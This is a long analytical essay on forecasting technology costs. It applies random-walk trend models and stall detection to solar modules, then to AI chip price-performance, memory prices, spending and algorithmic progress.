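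Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. The evidence at those horizons is thinner than the total of 6,391 forecasts suggests, because a long series yields far more forecasts than a short one. Applying the counting rule to the lengths of the 53 series shows that six of them (milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules) supply about 85% of the forecasts for 12 to 20 years ahead, with milk alone supplying about a third. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight does not change the overall picture, but equal weighting doesn't make up for the shortage of long records.

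### Flat years in a healthy trend

The model also gives the chance that noise alone will hide a trend. With the solar parameters treated as known, the expected fall after τ years is 0.10τ. Without autocorrelation, the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks is 0.15√τ. After three years the expected fall is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the cost is no lower than at the start if the shocks are at least 1.15 standard deviations above average, which has a 12% chance. With autocorrelation (θ = 0.63), the variance is K²(1.9τ − 0.9), and the chance rises to 18%.

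| Years ahead | Chance that cost is no lower, independent shocks | With θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 2% | 6% |

The three-year figure is higher than the 7% chance that a new low in solar prices stands for three years, because it also counts cases in which the price fell below its starting level and then rose again.

Such years are ordinary in American solar prices. The US Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22* shows the price of a module falling from $3.50 a watt to $0.39, not adjusted for inflation, but rising in 2008, 2014, 2016 and 2022. Those four years out of 16 match the table's 25% exactly only by luck, but a forecaster who declared a stall at every increase would have been wrong repeatedly.

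The chances depend on the parameters. Using data for more years, Lafond and colleagues estimated a faster drift for solar modules (−0.121) and almost the same volatility (0.153). With their θ of 0.23, these estimates lower the three-year chance from 18% to 11%.

### How long a flat spell must last to mean something

A flat spell becomes good evidence of a stall when noise is unlikely to have produced it. A common threshold is two standard deviations. After n years the trend should have lowered log cost by |μ|n, while independent shocks have a standard deviation of K√n. Setting |μ|n equal to 2K√n gives

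n = (2K/μ)².

For solar modules the threshold is (0.30/0.10)² = 9 years. Volatility tends to be higher in faster-improving technologies, and the straight line Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship gives a K of about 0.32 at a drift of −0.40, a fall of a third every year. The threshold for such a technology is (0.64/0.40)², or about 2.6 years. Autocorrelation nearly doubles the threshold for solar and adds about 70% to it for the faster technology.

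| Series | Drift a year | K | Years needed, independent shocks | With θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast technology, typical K | −0.40 | 0.32 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Cyclohexane | −0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 7 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 9 | 17 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 64 | 121 |

A stall in aluminium is practically impossible to recognise from the price alone, because doing so would take more years of data than the record covers. Three flat years count as a stall under the definition used here, but for solar modules they are weak evidence that anything has changed.

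The drift μ in the formula must come from the years before the flat spell, because including the flat years lowers it and makes the spell look less surprising. The two-standard-deviation threshold implies a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but this assumes that the forecaster fixed the starting year in advance. In practice, people notice a flat spell because it follows an unusually low price, and they check again every year, so false alarms are more common than that.

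A forecaster doesn't have to wait for the threshold before adjusting the forecast. Suppose a stall means that the drift drops to zero while K stays the same. A year of no change is then more likely under a stall than under the old trend by a factor of

e^(μ²/2K²),

which is 1.25 for solar modules and 2.2 for the fast technology. These factors can be combined with the stall hazard, using the working range of 2% to 5% a year and counting every year in which the stall could have begun. Before looking at prices, the chance that a stall has started within three years is 6% to 14%. After three years of no change it is 9% to 21% for solar modules and 27% to 50% for the fast technology. Autocorrelation would lower these figures, because a bad year then makes another one likely without any change in the trend.

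### Whether the range already includes stalls

Farmer and Lafond argue that their hindcasts covered the trend breaks in their series, so the errors they measured, and the θ they fitted to those errors, already reflect those breaks.

Thirteen series had already been screened out, so the forecast errors could not reflect a break bad enough to wipe out a technology's progress over its whole record. Lafond and colleagues, who used most of the same data, concede that the data probably have "a strong sample bias".

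Some of the evidence does support Farmer and Lafond's model. Forecast errors shrank as the fitting window grew from four to 16 past changes, by about as much as a constant trend would imply. If trends changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. However, fewer than half of the technologies had records long enough for a window of 16. Farmer and Lafond also found little sign of heavy tails (unusually frequent extreme shocks).

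Suppose, as an extreme case, that a fifth of all technologies stop improving for good on the day of the forecast. This is harsher than the evidence, since the 13 series are not 13 stalls. For technologies with solar's parameters, the mean squared error ten years ahead would rise by about half, and the typical error by 22%. For the fast technology, the mean squared error would be 2.7 times as large, because a stall would remove much more of the expected progress over those ten years. The screening therefore matters most for the technologies whose trends look most impressive.

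The model's range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a stall in the data makes very fast progress look more likely as well as very slow progress, even though stalls only make a technology more expensive than the trend.

### Three ways to widen the forecast

A forecaster who thinks the range is too optimistic can raise K, slow the drift, or model stalls explicitly. To compare these options on equal terms, suppose that in a ten-year forecast a stall has a 3.5% chance of starting each year, lasts five years, and happens at most once. Progress then resumes at the old rate without making up the lost ground. Under these assumptions, the chance of a stall within the ten years is 30%, and the average loss, including cases without a stall, is 1.2 years of progress.

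The other two remedies can be set to match. Slowing the drift by 12% gives the same average loss. Raising K by 7% for solar modules, or by 22% for the fast technology, gives the same mean squared error around the original central forecast. The table shows costs as a percentage of today's, using θ = 0.63. Under the model, costs have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the high case.

| Remedy | Solar modules, median | Solar modules, high case | Fast technology, median | Fast technology, high case |
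|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 105% | 1.8% | 17% |
| Wider K | 37% | 113% | 1.8% | 28% |
| Slower drift | 42% | 119% | 3.0% | 28% |
| Explicit stall | 41% | 126% | 2.8% | 45% |

The choice of method makes little difference for solar modules, because ordinary noise is already large enough to hide a five-year stall. For the fast technology, with a drift of −0.40, a five-year stall leaves the cost 7.4 times as high as it would have been. Only the explicit stall term produces a high case near that level, because spreading the loss over every possible future understates how high the cost would be after a stall.

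Raising K is the simplest change, but it also raises the chance of very fast progress, which stalls give no reason to expect. A slower drift suits a technology whose improvement is fading gradually. One version, the damped trend, shrinks the expected improvement by the same factor each year. With a factor of 0.975, ten years deliver about 8.7 years' worth of progress at the original rate, roughly the same as in the example. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) included a damped trend among several methods for predicting AI benchmark scores. With monthly data, every method that modelled the path of scores over time predicted better than repeating the latest score. That supports using a trend, but it does not show that damping improves one.

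The explicit term needs three extra numbers for how often stalls begin, how long they last, and how much of the lost progress is later recovered. Only the first has much of a base rate. The related Step And Wait model forecasts jumps and the gaps between them, but for product performance rather than cost. Some evidence favors keeping the term simple. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) forecast whether a technological capability would advance in a given year, and tested the forecasts on 2005 to 2023. A model with four predictors based on the capability's own record did better in most years than one that added 20 indicators about products on the market. The larger model was also overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability.

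An explicit stall term can count the same stall twice. Farmer and Lafond note that solar's departure from its trend in the 2000s is one reason its estimated volatility is so high. That estimate, K = 0.15, already includes a stall, so adding the full stall term would exaggerate the risk. For a fast-improving technology with a smooth record, K includes no stall, and the stall term is the better remedy. For a noisy technology that has already stalled and recovered, θ = 0.63 and an unaltered K are probably enough.

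### How the solar forecasts turned out

Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond both published solar forecasts that can now be compared with prices.

Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). These ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits. The paper puts the cost for industrial-scale systems at about two-thirds of the household figure, which makes the 2020 forecast for a large plant 4 cents.

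Evwind's *Average LCOE for photovoltaics (PV) stood at $0.044/kWh in 2023, IRENA says* reports the global average for large plants and the yearly falls before it. Working back through those falls gives about 5.2 cents in 2021, or a little under 4 cents in 2009 money. That is a very good result for a forecast made 11 years ahead, though it depends on the two-thirds ratio. Installation costs have fallen more slowly than module prices, so a comparison with household systems would probably look worse. The 2030 forecast looks less likely to be right. It implies 1.3 cents for a large plant, and the average was still 4.4 cents in 2025 after two years without progress. The upper end of the range, about 7 cents, will almost certainly hold.

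Farmer and Lafond's central forecast was that solar module prices would fall about 10% a year from their 2013 level of $0.82 per watt. That starting price and the later data come from different sources, so it is fairest to compare 2020 and 2022 prices with the 2013 price in the same series. Gapminder's figures follow European benchmark prices from 2010, and EIA's are American prices, adjusted here for inflation.

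| Year | Central forecast, share of 2013 price | 95% range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | 16% to 155% | 43% in Europe, 45% in the United States |
| 2022 | 41% | 11% to 154% | 35% in Europe, 42% in the United States |
| 2025 | 30% | 6% to 150% | About 8% |

The 2025 outcome is a year-end price of about $0.09 a watt, which Human Progress takes from an industry report. That is about $0.07 in 2013 money, against a central forecast of $0.25. The price is 1.6 standard deviations below the forecast with θ = 0.63, which is within the 95% range, but 2.2 below with independent shocks, which is outside it. Part of the gap reflects the recent price war among Chinese makers, so it may narrow.

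Farmer and Lafond also estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The real price would now have to rise about twelvefold in five years for that to happen.

The central forecast was good through 2022 but has been much too cautious since. The range contained all three outcomes, but the shocks accumulate, so the outcomes belong to one path and amount to little more than one test. Solar was also an unusually successful technology. Naam (2020) points out in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* that its prices fell faster in the 2010s than almost any credible forecast had predicted.

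A forecast made during the stall is a harder test. In 2004 a solar module cost $4.11 a watt in 2021 dollars. Extending the trend since 1980 gives $3.18 for 2007, but the actual price was $4.56. With K = 0.15 and θ = 0.63, that miss is about one standard deviation, so the best-known stall in solar prices was well within the forecast range.

After the stall, solar prices fell much further than a random-walk forecast would have predicted. Starting from the 2008 price of $4.15 and applying the average decline since 1980 gives $2.88 for 2013. Gapminder's price for 2013 is $0.73, almost three standard deviations lower. With Farmer and Lafond's own 2013 price, about $0.96 in the same money, the miss is still 2.3 standard deviations. The random walk treated the silicon shortage's effect on prices as permanent, but most of it was later reversed. Extending the 1980–2004 line instead gives $1.91, which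 is closer but still far too high.

The fitted line that Nagy and colleagues used had an advantage here because it ignored the recent high prices and returned to the long-run trend, which made their forecast drop sharply in its first year. When a temporary shortage is keeping a technology's cost high, a forecaster can run the calculation from both today's cost and the old trend line, and use the two results to set the range.

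## Forecasting the cost of AI compute

AI chips are harder to forecast than solar modules because the record of what buyers paid for them covers only three years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The unit of performance is bit-operations per second, in which a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 and one on 8-bit numbers counts as 8. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, the rate used so far, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

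Other methods give different rates from the same data. Using only the first and last figures, as Farmer and Lafond do, gives about 40% a year. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024, an average gain of 53% a year.

A longer comparison supports the fitted rate. In real terms, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is an average improvement of 49% a year, the same as the fitted rate. A comparison of two hand-picked chips doesn't reveal how much the rate varied in between, but it is some evidence that the rate didn't begin with the AI boom.

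### Where the gains came from

A given chip gets cheaper only slowly. The price Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which makes it about 25% better value after inflation. Most of the gain in average value comes from buyers moving to newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and 79% a year later.

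By then the average purchase was almost as good value for money as a GB300. Buyers had little to gain by switching to it, so further improvement depended mostly on Nvidia's next generation, due in the second half of 2026, or on cheaper chips from rivals. If value for money stayed flat in the first half of 2026, that would therefore be an ordinary pause between generations.

The table compares the H100 with the GB300 to show what kind of progress this was. The transistor counts and speeds are Nvidia's specifications, and the GB300's price is implied by Epoch AI's figures.

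| | H100 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2025 | $26,000 | about $42,000 | 1.6 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Transistors per dollar | 3.1 million | 4.9 million | 1.6 |
| Peak bit-operations per second | 1.6 × 10^16 | 6.0 × 10^16 | 3.8 |
| Bit-operations per second per transistor | 200,000 | 290,000 | 1.5 |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 6.1 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.3 |

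The GB300's gain per transistor comes entirely from using numbers with fewer bits. At 8 bits, it performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, or 4 × 10^16 bit-operations, which is no more per transistor than the H100. Its peak speed, 15 × 10^15 operations per second, is for 4-bit numbers. That helps developers whose models work at 4 bits, which is easier to achieve when running a finished model than when training one. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead lowers the fitted trend since 2023 from 49% to about 40% a year.

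Estimates at a fixed 32-bit precision are also lower, at about 1.4 times a year. Our World in Data uses this measure and warns that real performance may be higher, because AI training mostly uses less precise numbers. For example, the H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second at 32 bits and 989 trillion at 16 bits, so its bit-operation count is more than seven times as high at the lower precision. The two counts were equal on the P100. Chip designers achieved this increase by adding circuits that only multiply low-precision tables of numbers.

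Gains from lower precision and specialized circuits run out. Going from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and then 4 bits takes three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. If each of those doubled the speed with no loss of accuracy, which is optimistic, the result would be a fourfold gain, equal to three and a half years of growth at 49% a year. Designers also can't keep converting general-purpose circuits to AI arithmetic once most of the chip already does it.

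The trend could continue, since the average annual gain of 49% over nine years already includes several successive one-off gains. Over five years, improving 1.49 times a year gives a total gain of 7.3 times, and improving 1.4 times a year gives 5.4 times. That difference is smaller than the error in any forecast that long. It's sensible to use 1.49 for work that can use the newest formats and 1.4 for work that can't.

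### Limits on the cost of a chip

#### Transistors

For decades, each new manufacturing process made transistors cheaper because the number that fit on a silicon wafer grew faster than the wafer's price. That may no longer be true. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, advertises about 15% more transistors per unit of area for its 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre one. If a 2-nanometre wafer costs over 15% more and the same share of its chips work, each transistor becomes more expensive. TSMC and its customers don't publish wafer prices, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether the cost per transistor has stopped falling.

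A stall in manufacturing processes would not immediately stop price-performance from improving. TSMC makes both the H100 and the GB300 on versions of its 4-nanometre process, so the 2.3-fold gain in price-performance between them didn't need a new process. The 1.6-fold rise in transistors per dollar must have come from sources such as better yields, cheaper wafers on a mature process, or a smaller profit per transistor. None of these can continue for long without new processes that make transistors cheaper.

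#### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an advanced packaging step to connect them to the processor. Packaging held back chip sales in 2023 and 2024, until TSMC expanded its capacity. In 2026 memory was in short supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) also lists TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers as scarce.

In February, the market researcher TrendForce (2026) forecast that contract prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter. In March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second quarter. TrendForce forecast a rise of 13% to 18% for server DRAM in the third quarter and, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026),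 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM in the fourth. Together, these forecasts imply that prices roughly quadrupled within a year, although the third-quarter figure covers a slightly different product.

A fourfold rise in one component can cancel a year or more of progress. If memory starts at 20% of the cost of a server and everything else stays the same, the new cost is

0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

times the old one. A year of 49% better chips would not make up for it. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their own component costs had gone up, so buyers may have done worse than this.

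HBM prices will probably rise further. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports TrendForce's explanation that annual contracts had kept memory makers from raising HBM prices as fast as the market rose, and that the makers would seek increases for 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest type. At those prices, 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as the GB300 has, would cost $6,900 to $12,700, or 16% to 30% of the GB300's whole price.

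#### Sellers' margins

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.5 times as much as the GB300. The two prices aren't comparable, because the GB300 price includes the high margin that Nvidia charges its customers, while the TPU price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google pays them directly because it designs the chip and mostly uses it in its own data centres.

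Competition could lower chip prices considerably. If a seller keeps 75% of the price as gross margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. Cutting the margin to 50% brings the price down to $20,000. That equals 1.7 years of growth at the trend rate, but this gain can happen only once. Google has begun selling its chips to outside customers, so Nvidia already faces a competing product.

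The mix of chips also affects average performance per dollar. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, both in-house chips, made up about 5% of spending at the end of 2025. If their share rose to 25%, the average would rise by about a quarter even if no chip improved. A forecaster should check for a change in the mix before treating a jump in the series as technical progress.

#### Power

The series leaves out electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously for five years costs about $4,900, compared with a purchase price of $26,000. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost by about 16%, so expensive power slows the decline in cost but is unlikely to stop it soon.

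Electricity's share of the cost is growing, however. By the same arithmetic, it is about 16% of the H100's five-year cost and 19% of the GB300's. The GB300 draws twice as much power as the H100 for 3.8 times the performance, so its energy per operation has fallen by less than its price per operation. If that continues, electricity will eventually limit how far the total cost can fall, as installation does for wind. The more immediate problem is that companies can't always get a grid connection, which limits how many chips they can run more than it raises the cost of each.

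### Whether 2026 was a stall

Renting an AI chip became more expensive in 2026, at least for much of the year. SemiAnalysis, which surveys over 100 buyers and sellers, puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. If rents had fallen in line with the cost of compute, the March price would have been about $1.44. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

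Posted prices support this, but less clearly. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares median hourly rates between October 2024 and November 2026. For chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. For the newest group it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but most of those chips weren't on sale in October 2024, so much of the increase comes from faster chips joining the list rather than from higher prices for the same computation.

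Rents for AI chips may already have started to fall. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Memory prices seem likely to take longer to fall. EconoTimes reports forecasts that DRAM prices will rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, with quarterly increases shrinking to 0% to 5% later in the year. DRAM would then end the year 8% to 31% more expensive than it started.

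The recent price increases don't yet count as a stall. The H100's rental price last reached a low in October 2025, so a stall can't be confirmed under the three-year rule before late 2028. It's also unclear whether production costs have risen. TrendForce attributes the increases in memory prices to demand from data centres, which gave suppliers more pricing power. That makes 2026 look like the silicon shortage in solar power, when the price of a scarce input hid continuing improvement in everything else. The supplier's margin is still a cost to a cloud company buying the memory.

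The main uncertainty is how long the shortage will last. TrendForce already expects too little server memory in 2027, and a new memory plant takes years to build. A forecast for 2027 should therefore start from the prices companies are paying now. For 2030, the old trend line is a reasonable second starting point, since the extra supply should have arrived by then.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply. Tokens became cheaper because of low-cost open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Token prices are unreliable evidence about chip costs because they also depend on algorithms and on how much money sellers are willing to lose.

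Epoch AI's series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025, so it contains none of this. Extending it would only partly help, because it uses a single price for the whole life of every chip except the H100. It wouldn't show a later rise in what buyers pay for any of the other chips.

### The range for chips

The record has only about three yearly changes, and a forecaster can't learn much about volatility from three changes. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted between volatility and rate of improvement supplies a substitute:

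K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|.

A gain of 49% a year corresponds to a μ of −0.40, which gives a K of about 0.32, the same as for the fast technology in the earlier tables. The two changes between yearly averages have a standard deviation of 0.31, which is close to K but very weak evidence for it, because with two observations a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.14 to 10.

The next step is to put K into the error formula for a random walk, with m = 3 past changes and the autocorrelation parameter θ = 0.63. After three years the expected gain in log performance per dollar is 1.20, and the standard deviation of the forecast error is

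0.32 × √8.7 = 0.95.

Zero gain is therefore about 1.26 standard deviations below the forecast, so the chance of no gain is roughly 10%. The nine-year comparison between the P100 and the GB300 gives some reason to use m = 9 instead, which makes the estimate of the drift more certain and lowers the chance to 7%.

| Years ahead | Central gain | 90% range, m = 3 | Chance of no gain, m = 3 | Chance of no gain, m = 9 |
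|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 0.8× to 2.7× | 13% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.3× | 0.7× to 16× | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 7.3× | 0.7× to 81× | 9% | 4% |

The top of the range isn't believable. An 81-fold gain in five years means growth of 140% a year, far faster than anything in the nine-year comparison. The formula gives such a high figure because it is symmetrical and a three-year record is too short to rule out a much faster true drift. With m = 9, the five-year range is 1.1 to 50 times, and the top is still too high. The lower end is more believable, because shortages and missed chip generations can produce it.

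These ranges are much wider than the one implied by Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% a year, which compounds to a factor of 4.7 to 12.6 over five years. That interval covers uncertainty about the slope of the fitted line between 2023 and 2025, but not the shocks that will hit prices after 2025. Using it as a forecast range is probably the easiest mistake to make with this series.

The borrowed K can also be too high. Transistors, the closest technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, have a volatility of 0.24, although they improved faster than chips do now. Using 0.24 lowers the chance of no gain over three years from 10% to about 5%. The higher value seems safer, because the price of a finished chip changes with margins, memory prices and release dates, and a price series for individual transistors mostly smooths out those changes. Both estimates assume that the underlying trend doesn't change.

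### Time or production

A forecast based on production requires an estimate of the industry's cumulative output. Multiplying each quarter's spending by performance per dollar gives the computing capacity sold. Capacity sold was 3.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2023, and 3.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Cumulative capacity, including earlier output estimated by Lafond and colleagues' method, grew about 3.5-fold a year, an r of 1.27.

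Sahal's identity then gives the Wright's law exponent:

ω = −0.40 / 1.27 = −0.315,

or a learning rate of 20% per doubling. That is the traditional figure for solar modules, which is reassuring but doesn't show that production caused the gains.

The two predictors give the same forecast only if spending on chips keeps rising about 2.4-fold a year, because r combines growth in spending with growth in what each dollar buys. Spending growth has already slowed, from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 1.6-fold in 2025. In 2025 dollars, buyers spent $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. The table shows performance per dollar after five years under different spending paths, starting from the spending rate at the end of 2025.

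| Yearly spending on AI chips | Time only | Production only | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 7.3× | 1.6× | 3.6× |
| Stays at its late-2025 rate | 7.3× | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| Grows 30% a year | 7.3× | 2.6× | 4.6× |
| Grows 2.4-fold a year | 7.3× | 6.5× | 7.0× |

The production-only column is the least convincing of the three. Growth in spending slowed sharply in 2025, yet price-performance jumped by 91% that year because Blackwell arrived. Much of what lowers the cost of a chip also happens outside AI. TSMC learns from making phone and laptop processors, so cumulative production of AI chips is only part of the relevant experience. But the time-only column assumes that Nvidia and its rivals would release new chips at the same pace with half the revenue, which is hard to believe.

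With flat spending, the two forecasts differ by 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, slightly more than the usual five-year error of about 1.2 with m = 9. With 30% growth in spending, they differ by 1.05, which is less than that error. By the rule for choosing a predictor, the time-based forecast is therefore good enough as long as spending keeps growing. A forecaster who expects that growth to stop should use the half-and-half figure of about four times.

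### Spending can stop for its own reasons

Spending on chips needs its own forecast, because it can halve in a year if lenders get nervous.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats this as a serious possibility. It describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's figures. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases, purchase agreements and guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres,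 so outsiders can't easily tell whether the borrowers could keep up payments if AI earned less than they expect.

There are signs that it might. Phillips reports that businesses are using more AI but that growth in their spending on it has slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, explains that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of the work. The slowdown is the kind of revision to expected revenue that the Bank has in mind, though it doesn't settle what the cloud companies will do, since they are investing for later years.

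Spending can also grow without buying much more compute. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) projected that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. That leaves $105 for everything else in 2026 and $95 in 2027, so spending on processors, networks and buildings would fall by about 9% in 2027 while total spending rose by half. The 68% share may prove too high, but the calculation shows why forecasters can't simply multiply rising budgets by the old price-performance trend.

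The growth of individual training runs has a limit too. If spending on the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year while total spending on chips grows 1.6-fold, as in 2025, the largest run's share of the total slightly more than doubles each year. Starting from 5% of the industry's chips, the largest run would need all of them within about four years. Before then, either total spending has to grow faster or spending on the largest run has to grow more slowly.

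Fast growth in spending also tends to hold back price-performance, so a forecaster shouldn't sample the two independently. In a boom, buyers compete for scarce chips and memory and prices rise, as they did in early 2026. In a bust, demand weakens and prices fall. If spending halved and chip prices fell by 30% in a year, a dollar would buy 43% more compute, which would be one of the best years for price-performance. But companies would buy 29% less compute in total.

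## Forecasting algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress accounts for about half of the yearly growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. It is the hardest part to measure because it has no natural unit or market price.

### Why a fixed score is a poor unit

A watt of solar capacity is the same now as in 1980, but AI has no such fixed unit. Forecasters instead choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and measure how much less it takes to reach that level than it did a year ago. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measures the training resources needed to reach the same performance. Other researchers use the price customers pay to run a model that reaches a given score.

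Neither figure is a cost per physical unit such as a watt or a tonne. Most AI benchmarks go from very hard to nearly solved within a few years, and some within months, so a long record has to combine many tests. The solar price series combines three sources, while Epoch AI's scale of AI capability combines 38 benchmarks.

Developers can also raise a score by spending more each time a model runs. Reasoning models write out long passages of working before they answer, and longer passages cost more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI test. A measure based only on training compute counts the higher score as algorithmic progress and leaves out the running cost.

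Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run, so progress measured against an LSTM continues whenever runs get bigger. Progress over the same years could be almost zero when measured against an early Transformer.

### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Epoch AI reached its figure of about six in two steps. It first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

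score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

It then split that gain between compute and algorithms by assuming

C = k log F + b.

F is the number of operations used in training, k is the gain in capability from each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Epoch AI looked at three families of Llama models. Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes, so b should be the same within a family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of

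e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

each year. Fivefold growth in training compute adds 0.168 × log 5, or 0.27 a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of the total gain.

The weak point is k, because a small k attributes little capability to compute and the rest to algorithms. The first two Llama families imply algorithmic gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Epoch AI distrusts the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Epoch AI's full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of ninefold a year.

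Errors in F matter as well, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of most commercial models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates have usually been too high. If those estimates were right at the start of a three-year record and three times too high at the end, they would overstate the growth of compute by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, a year. The estimate of algorithmic progress would be too low by the same factor, so the true rate would be about 8.7 rather than six.

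Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. That supports a high rate, but a forecaster can't convert a ceiling on compute into a yearly growth factor. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. As Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more compute.

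### What it costs to buy a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues matched benchmark results with the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They used GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs). Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

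At a fixed score, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test, 11.7 on the mathematics test and 4.7 on the software test. The software figure comes from only 13 observations, and its 90% interval includes a rise in price.

Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain part of these falls. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition keeps prices close to cost. For these models, the factors were 4.6 for science and 4.7 for mathematics. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2 and 3.3. Using the chip trend of 1.49 a year instead would leave about 3.1, so the choice of trend hardly matters here.

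The choice of models matters much more. When every open-weight model is included, not just the best value at each date, the science figure drops to 0.85 after the hardware adjustment, which means no progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest, so a forecaster who tracked only low-scoring models might think progress had nearly stopped.

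Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year.

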